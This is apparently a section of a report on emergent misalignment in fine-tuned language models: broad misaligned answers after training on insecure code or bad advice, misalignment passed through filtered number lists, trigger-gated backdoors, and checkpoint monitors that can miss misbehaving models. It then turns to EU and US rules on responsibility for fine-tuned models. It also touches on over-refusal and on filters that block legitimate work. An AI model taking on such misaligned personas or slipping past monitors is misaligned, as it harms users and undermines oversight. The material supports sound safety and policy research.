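Training a model on one narrow kind of bad behaviour can change its behaviour far more widely. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026, *Nature*) call this emergent misalignment. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without comment or warning. As expected, the model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. But its answers to questions unrelated to code also included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology and illegal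 advice.

The main test used eight open questions, such as what the model would do as ruler of the world. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence, and an answer counted as misaligned if it was coherent but scored below 30 for alignment. The fine-tuned GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and the original never did. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. However, the researchers had selected these eight questions. Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, points out that the fine-tuned GPT-4o's rate was only 6% on 48 other questions fixed in advance.

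Betley and colleagues ran three comparisons to find the cause. Training on secure code did not produce the effect, and neither did training on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. Models trained to comply with harmful requests did comply, but did not become broadly misaligned. The insecure-code models became broadly misaligned but usually still refused openly harmful requests, so a firm that measured only its harmful-response rate could miss emergent misalignment.

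Researchers have produced the same effect with other kinds of data, including bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports, at rates of up to 40%. Betley and colleagues also used lists of numbers written by a model instructed to be evil, which often included numbers such as 666. The effect was stronger when the test questions were formatted like the training examples. It also appeared in a base model trained on insecure code, so the developer's post-training can't be the only cause.

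### How widely the effect replicates

Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open-weight models on 13 datasets and tested them for eight kinds of bad behaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They left out test questions from the same field as the training data. Because some behaviours were already common before training, they measured each change as a share of the room left for it to grow:

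Δ = (rate after − rate before) / (1 − rate before)

If a model deceives in 60% of its answers before training and 80% after, Δ is the increase (0.2) divided by the largest possible increase (0.4), or 0.5. Averaged over all behaviours and datasets, Δ was 0.565 for Ministral 3 14B, 0.306 for Llama 3.3 70B, 0.079 for Gemma 4 31B and 0.001 for Qwen3.8 27B.

Both extreme results need some caution. Ministral also lost 6.7 points of general ability, so some of its bad answers may have been mistakes. Because of Qwen3.8's unusual design, the LoRA adapters left part of most layers untouched, which may explain its result better than any special resistance. The researchers trained each model only once on each dataset, so they could not measure how much the results vary between runs.

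Betley and colleagues had found more misalignment in more capable models, but Domingues and colleagues found no clear link with size, and the two newest models changed least. On average across the eight models, training on the original insecure-code data led to a misalignment rate of zero on the original eight questions, but it still increased discrimination (Δ = 0.18). The rates for GPT-4o are therefore a poor guide to other models, and the eight questions can miss real changes.

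Other researchers doubt that the effect is as distinctive as it first seemed. Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, trained a model on harmless data about aesthetic preferences. Of its 918 coherent answers, 54 (5.9%) counted as misaligned, compared with 4.0% in an earlier experiment with insecure code. A low rate after training on bad behaviour may therefore reflect a general weakening of the model's safeguards. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) also found the effect sensitive to minor properties of the data. Misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, largely because those examples differed in length from the bad ones. After matching the lengths, the researchers could repeatedly make the models misaligned and then aligned again.

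### Why narrow training spreads

Nadaf distinguishes two kinds of explanation. On the inference account, which resembles the persona selection model of Marks and colleagues, the training examples change the network's picture of who is answering. Flaws slipped into people's code suggest a malicious assistant, and that picture then affects every answer. On the accumulation account, some of the weight changes that help with the narrow task also happen to affect unrelated behaviour, so the broad change is a by-product. The comparison with insecure code that users had requested supports the inference account, because the code was the same and only the apparent intent differed.

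Nadaf looked for an internal representation of a reckless speaker in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful training. He ran identical responses through the model twice, after prompts that described the speaker first as reckless and then as careful. The difference in internal activity was similar across four unrelated topics. When Nadaf blocked this pattern throughout fine-tuning, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero. Blocking a random pattern of the same size had no effect. Adding the reckless pattern to the original model, without fine-tuning, produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

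However, blocking the pattern also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour, so the experiment can't show that the pattern is responsible for only the broad change. Intent did not clearly have the expected effect in this model either. After 375 training steps, versions trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8% to 5.2% of the time, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for versions trained on the same code presented as educational.

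Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found more support for a pre-existing tendency in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. They used a model's internal activity on particular questions before narrow fine-tuning to predict how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards. The prediction worked even with activity from the pretrained model. Pretraining therefore seems to influence where misalignment appears, but the result does not establish that the network is drawing conclusions about a character.

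### Safety examples and smaller changes

The simplest defence is to mix refusals of harmful requests into the customer's data. Qi and colleagues tested this by training GPT-3.5 Turbo on the Alpaca dataset. The original model gave harmful responses 5.5% of the time, which rose to 31.8% after training without safety examples. Adding 500 safety examples lowered the rate to 19.7%, and adding 1,000 lowered it to 22.1%. Guo and colleagues got much better results by training on refusals afterwards, when thousands of ordinary examples no longer diluted them. The two experiments used different models, so the order of training may not fully explain the difference.

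Repair on this scale takes little computing time, but the customer still needs good examples. Henderson and colleagues found that most companies keep their safety measures private, so customers have to write their own examples. A model can also learn to refuse too much. Guo and colleagues found little change on most general tests after the repair, but multiple-choice questions don't measure whether a model has started refusing harmless requests.

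Another approach is to limit how far fine-tuning moves the weights. LoRA does this by training only a small add-on. Adaptive sharpness-aware minimisation (ASAM) looks for weights at which small changes do little harm to the loss. It first shifts the weights in the direction that makes the loss worse, then uses the gradient at that point to update the original weights, which takes about twice as much computation as ordinary training. Guo and colleagues compared both with full fine-tuning on Alpaca:

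| Model and method | Harmful responses after 100 examples | After 5,000 examples | MMLU score after 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, full | 75.4% | 71.2% | 28.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, ASAM | 63.3% | 68.5% | 35.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, LoRA | 2.4% | 44.8% | 65.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, full | 63.6% | 57.9% | 50.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, ASAM | 32.7% | 60.3% | 61.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, LoRA | 4.5% | 9.1% | 71.7% |

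LoRA did far better than ASAM and preserved general ability, but its protection of Llama weakened as the amount of training data grew. Even with 100 examples, the benefit was inconsistent. In the version of Llama with 256 extra refusals, the harmful-response rate still rose from 0% to 24.5% with LoRA. Some of the protection may also come from the model learning less of the new task. The researchers could not rule this out because they measured general ability rather than success at that task. With image generators, Alam and colleagues found that LoRA made six of the eleven methods more robust and four less robust.

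Similar measures help against emergent misalignment. In experiments that Betley and colleagues cite, insecure code had to make up at least 75% of the training examples to cause the misalignment, and later training on a small number of good examples greatly reduced it. Stopping the training early is less promising, because misalignment in their Qwen model grew while the model was still learning the coding task. Nadaf's blocking method removed all measured misalignment, but a customer could not use it to teach a task if it also prevents the model from learning that task.

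### Screening data and testing the result

A company that offers fine-tuning can screen the data that customers upload. This should catch openly harmful examples, but a dataset like Alpaca contains nothing to flag. Misalignment can also pass through data that looks meaningless, as preferences did in the experiments on subliminal learning. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes how researchers made a version of GPT-4.1 misaligned by training it on insecure code, then used it to generate lists of numbers. They removed every list containing any of 34 numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but training on the remaining lists could still make another model misaligned. Screening also reduces customers' privacy, because the company has to inspect their data.

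Testing the finished model avoids having to guess which data is dangerous. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) describes tests on checkpoints during training, so that a firm can stop training or return to an earlier checkpoint. At each checkpoint, the model answers 72 open questions once, and a misalignment rate above 6% marks the checkpoint as dangerous. If the judge can score all 72 answers, at least five must be misaligned to exceed that threshold. A model that misbehaves 8% of the time would still pass about three times in ten, because by chance it would give four or fewer misaligned answers.

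More questions make such misses rarer, but no test can prove a model safe. If the clinic's software firm sends 300 harmful requests and gets no harmful answers, it can be 95% confident only that the true rate on similar requests is below about 1%. A wider range of questions also matters, because tests for harmful responses and tests for emergent misalignment detect different problems. Some behaviour appears only in particular circumstances. Betley and colleagues trained models that were misaligned only when a message contained a trigger, and Domingues and colleagues cite evidence that some defences hide misalignment in this way instead of removing it. The firm should therefore test the model with its real system prompt, documents and tools.

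### Filters outside the model

Fine-tuning can't weaken a filter that runs as a separate program. A developer that hosts the customised model can keep screening requests and answers, however the weights have changed. But filters sometimes block legitimate work, as Fable's cybersecurity safeguards did, and they catch only what their developers designed them to recognise. A classifier for questions about biological weapons is unlikely to flag bad financial advice from a misaligned model.

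This protection ends when people download the weights, because anyone who runs the model themselves can leave the filter out. The clinic could still use a filter to protect its patients from a damaged model, but the developer can't see what other users ask or recall their copies. People were downloading OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote their paper, and OpenAI had no reliable way to withdraw it.

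Developers of open-weight models can build more protection into the weights, as Meta did with Muse Spark Open, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning can undo any such safeguard. Developers can therefore realistically aim to make removing safeguards slow and expensive. Filtering the pretraining data outlasted other safeguards in *Deep Ignorance*, but it does much less to preserve habits such as refusing, which don't depend on the model lacking knowledge.

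## Who is responsible for a customised model

When fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, the company that trained the model and the business that customised it have both shaped the result. The European Union's AI Act divides the legal duties between them, with one set for the provider of a general-purpose AI model (its term for roughly what others call a foundation model) and another for the provider of an AI system, such as the clinic's appointment assistant. A company that sells a product built on its own model has both sets of duties.

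### The EU definition

Under the Act, a general-purpose AI model is one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can become part of many different products. This excludes models still in research that their developer has not yet put on the market.

Generality is hard to check, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) include a numerical guide. A model probably counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ operations and it can generate text or speech, or turn text into images or video. The Commission chose this figure because training a model with a billion parameters on a large amount of data typically takes about that many operations. The research group Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold, according to The Stack's *Not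 sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

The threshold has exceptions. A model that can only transcribe speech does not count even if its training took 10²⁴ operations, and an unusually versatile model counts even if its training fell below the threshold. Models that predict protein structure would probably fall outside the guide because they produce neither language nor pictures, although the *International AI Safety Report 2026* treats them as general-purpose AI.

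The Commission also uses "model" more broadly than engineers do. It treats a model as starting with its main pretraining run and including everything the same developer does to it afterwards. Muse Spark 1.3 and Muse Spark Open have different weights but share a base model, so they would seem to count as one model under this definition.

### Models with systemic risk

The Act has stricter rules for models with "systemic risk", meaning the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models. It presumes a model is in this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations in total. The Commission can also add models below that threshold.

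The compute total includes post-training and the generation of unpublished synthetic data, even data the developer later threw away. An operation on 4-bit numbers counts as much as one on 16-bit numbers. The developer can leave out safety tests and the training of a teacher model used for distillation.

By the simple rule, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's pretraining took about 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations, 3% below the 10²⁵ threshold. Including attention and post-training probably brings the total above it.

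A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed or will cross the threshold. The developer can seek an exemption by arguing that the model is not among the most advanced, but not by pointing to its safeguards, because the Commission treats safeguards as a way to manage the risk rather than evidence that there is none.

### What the model's provider owes its customers

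The table shows how the duties vary. The last column applies to both open and closed models.

| Duty of the model's provider | Most general-purpose models | Free and open-source models | Models with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give documentation to downstream developers | Yes | No | Yes |
| Keep technical documentation for regulators | Yes | No | Yes |
| Appoint an EU representative, if based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
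| Have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Test the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect against theft | No | No | Yes |

In its answers to common questions, the European Commission lists what the documentation for downstream developers should include:

- the tasks the model is meant for and the provider's rules on acceptable use
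- its architecture, parameters, and input and output formats
- instructions for building it into a product, including the tools and infrastructure it needs
- the type and origin of its training data, and how the provider selected it

The provider must supply this without being asked. The clinic's software firm could therefore learn unpublished details about a closed model. But the list does not include the amount of computation used in training or the full results of the developer's tests, which belong in the documentation for regulators.

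To qualify for the open-source exemptions, a developer must let anyone obtain, use, modify and redistribute the model without payment, though the licence can forbid particular dangerous uses if the restriction is proportionate. The developer must also publish the weights, the architecture and information on how to use the model, including its capabilities and limitations. Prelude 9B, which is above the 10²³ threshold and has an Apache 2.0 licence, probably qualifies. Muse Spark Open probably does not, because its licence limits commercial use.

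### Enforcement

These duties have applied since August 2, 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now demand information, test models, require changes and order providers to withdraw a model from the market. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models released before the duties began have until August 2, 2027 to make those models comply.

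The Commission's AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies. It expects to use its formal powers when these fail, according to CADE's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more details about recent safety incidents. It asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since.

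The guidelines seem to be unchanged since July 18, 2025. The law firm Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) gives two dates in 2026 for guidelines on general-purpose models, but describes the same 10²³ threshold. In May 2026, the Commission's page still listed only the 2025 version.

The timetable for AI systems did change in 2026. An amendment to the Act postponed the rules for high-risk uses, such as recruitment and education, to December 2, 2027, and the rules for AI used as a safety component in regulated products to August 2, 2028.

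### The one-third rule

The Act does not specify when someone who modifies another company's model becomes the provider of the modified version. The Commission's answer is that this happens only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a guide, it uses the ratio

training compute of the modification / training compute of the original model > 1/3

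The hospital group's fine-tune of DeepSeek-V4-Pro took about 8.8 × 10¹⁸ operations. This limit, a third of the model's pretraining compute, is about 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations, or roughly 370,000 times as much. To reach it, the group would have to train the model on about 11 trillion tokens. System prompts, retrieved documents and stored memories involve no training, so the ratio doesn't measure them.

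A customer often doesn't know how much compute the original training took. If it can't estimate the figure, it uses a third of the relevant threshold instead, which is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10²² for any other. This substitute limit is usually stricter than the true one. Prelude's training took about 5.4 × 10²³ operations, so its true limit is 1.8 × 10²³, more than five times the substitute.

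A business that does cross the limit has to document only its own changes, and its copyright policy and data summary cover only the data it added. But if the original model has systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified one does too, and the business must test it, reduce its risks and report incidents.

With a fine-tuning service, it may be unclear whether the customer or the developer modified the model. The Commission suggests that control of the weights may be an important factor, which would favour treating the developer as the modifier.

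The draft of April 2025, described in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), set a fixed limit. A business became the provider of an ordinary general-purpose model if its modification used more than about 3 × 10²¹ operations. For a model like Prelude, the final limit is about 60 times higher. The Commission chose a ratio because the same training data takes more computation on a larger model, so a fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more harshly.

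The draft had a second test, which the final rules on modification leave out. A business would have become a provider with systemic-risk duties if its training pushed the combined total above 10²⁵ operations. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, supported this test because it would have stopped companies from avoiding the stricter duties by splitting the training between them. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10²⁴ operations and another adds 2 × 10²⁴. The total is 1.1 × 10²⁵, but the second company has added only 22% to the original amount, so the one-third rule would not make it a provider. The Commission could still intervene by designating the model itself.

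### The objection to counting compute

Hacker and Holweg's main criticism of a compute threshold can be set out in four steps:

1. A business should take on a provider's duties if it significantly changes a model's risks.
2. A small fine-tune can change those risks significantly.
3. The one-third rule measures compute, and a small fine-tune uses very little.
4. The rule therefore misses some of the changes that matter.

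The Commission accepts most of the first step, since its own test is whether a change is significant, and the ratio is only a guide to that. The evidence for the second step is strong for refusals, because training on 100 harmless examples made two models answer most harmful requests. But a model can lose its refusals without gaining capabilities or posing systemic risk. A small model that will answer anything may know little that is dangerous. The same loss is much more serious in a model that can break into computer networks, so the objection is strongest for the most capable open-weight models.

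Hacker and Holweg give the example of an organisation that fine-tunes a powerful model on hate speech from the website 4chan. If only original developers had duties, nobody would have to test the fine-tuned model. The original developer did not do the fine-tuning and may not know about it, and a chatbot is not normally a high-risk system under the Act.

One objection to a stricter rule is that it would burden small firms. If everyone who fine-tuned a model became a provider, the clinic's software firm would need regulatory documentation for an adapter that only makes replies brisker. Hacker and Holweg agree that a full evaluation after every fine-tune would be too much for many businesses. This is a good reason not to give small firms all of a provider's duties, but a much weaker reason not to ask them for a short safety test, which might need only a few hundred requests.

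Another reply is that businesses have separate duties for the products they sell. If the recruitment agency uses a model to rank applicants, it is dealing with a high-risk system, however little training it did. But the rules for high-risk systems do not apply until December 2027, and they cover only certain uses. With an ordinary chatbot, a business's main duty is to make clear that people are talking to an AI. Businesses may also have to pay for harm their products cause, since the Commission's guidelines do not affect liability law. Liability gives a firm a reason to be careful, but it usually applies only after someone has been hurt and can show why.

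The Commission can also look at individual cases. The one-third figure is an "indicative criterion", the guidelines are not binding, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final word on what the Act means. A small fine-tune that greatly increased systemic risk could in principle make its author a provider, but few firms are likely to assume that it does. The Commission says in its published answers that firms become providers only in exceptional circumstances, "specifically" when they exceed one third, and the guidelines include no test for dangerous changes below that level.

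The Commission's reasoning implies a further defence. The Commission makes the modifier responsible above the one-third threshold because the original provider can't reasonably foresee how such a large change will affect systemic risk. Below that threshold, the original provider of a systemic-risk model should presumably consider what ordinary fine-tuning might do. This works fairly well for a hosted model, but the developer of an open-weight model can't stop people from removing the refusals.

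Together, these replies justify a high threshold for the full set of duties. But someone who removes the refusals from a capable open-weight model and uploads the result may have no duty to test it, because the fine-tune is too small to meet the threshold and there is no product to regulate.

Hacker and Holweg would keep the compute threshold and add "consequence scanning", a short, structured review of what could go wrong. If the review found a major risk, the business customising the model would become a provider, however little compute it had used. Fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data would normally pass, while fine-tuning on hate speech would not. The review could also cover changes that involve no training, such as connecting a model to a nuclear regulator's files.

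This would catch modifications that look dangerous in advance, but would be less reliable at catching accidental damage from harmless-looking data such as Alpaca. Comparing harmful-response rates before and after training would therefore also help.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a foundation model as one trained on a broad dataset, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. Most of the law's duties concern frontier models, which are foundation models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be well below this threshold, which is ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

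SB 53's 10²⁶ threshold counts the computing power used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material changes by the developer. The law has no equivalent of the one-third rule. A frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, enough computing power to reach the threshold, so the hospital group would not become one by fine-tuning somebody else's frontier model. The strictest duties apply only to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

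The RAISE Act, which New York's legislature passed in June 2025, defined a frontier model somewhat differently, as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a computing cost above $100 million. It also covered a model distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million. That would have included some models whose own training used far fewer than 10²⁶ operations, whereas the EU's method lets a developer leave out the computation used to train the teacher model.

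Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing with the legislature on changes, including the revenue test, that brought it closer to California's law. The amended act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Neither state's law is likely to make the clinic's software firm responsible for the model it customises, though both require more openness from the largest developers. In California, a frontier developer must publish a new transparency report when it releases a substantially modified version of a frontier model.

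### What a downstream developer can check

The software firm should check the licence first. If a model's developer has clearly excluded the EU market and the firm builds the model into a product for that market anyway, the Commission regards the firm as the model's provider. The firm could then have all of a provider's duties without having trained anything.

The product's name may also matter. In an example from the law firm CMS's *General-purpose AI models*, a company that sells a lightly fine-tuned model as a chatbot under its own brand is the provider of the system but not of the model. Hacker and Holweg think a name suggesting the company helped develop the model, such as "PromptCompany-GPT", could make the company the model's provider too. A name that doesn't suggest this is the more cautious choice.

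Contracts can settle some of the uncertainty. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), another law firm's analysis, suggests that a licence could state that anyone who releases a modified model under their own name becomes its provider. However, an open model could lose its exemptions if its licence adds conditions. CMS also advises firms to keep a record of why their modifications fall below the threshold, which for the clinic's adapter would take one line of arithmetic.

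System cards are the best public source on a model's safety, but the firm has to check which version, such as Mythos or Fable, the developer tested. The firm should also look for tests in its patients' languages and with tools like its own. No system card can cover the firm's own instructions, documents or fine-tuning.

Developers also leave a great deal undisclosed. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index, which rates companies out of 100 on what they disclose, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Companies disclosed least about their training data, computing power and what happens once people use their models. A firm that needs to know whether the training data included much Somali may have to ask the developer or run its own tests on the model.

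If the service offers a fixed version of the model, the firm should use that rather than a name that always points to the newest version. It should record the version, system prompt, adapter, tools and settings so that it can reproduce a fault. Even then, the developer may change a filter or a fallback model without changing the weights, and it will eventually retire the fixed version.

The firm should therefore repeat its safety tests whenever it fine-tunes the model, rewrites the system prompt or connects a new tool, and whenever the developer announces an update. The tests should include harmful requests, harmless requests that an overcautious model might refuse, and cases specific to the clinic, such as a patient who asks for another patient's appointment time.

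Hacker and Holweg recommend that the model's developer test the original in general use and the customer test the adapted version in its own setting. If the customer keeps access to the original, it can send the same requests to both versions several times. A failure that appears only in the adapted version probably comes from the customisation, which the customer can correct. If the original fails too, the customer can report the fault to the developer. It can also complain to the AI Office if it has reason to think the developer has broken the Act, for example by withholding required documentation.
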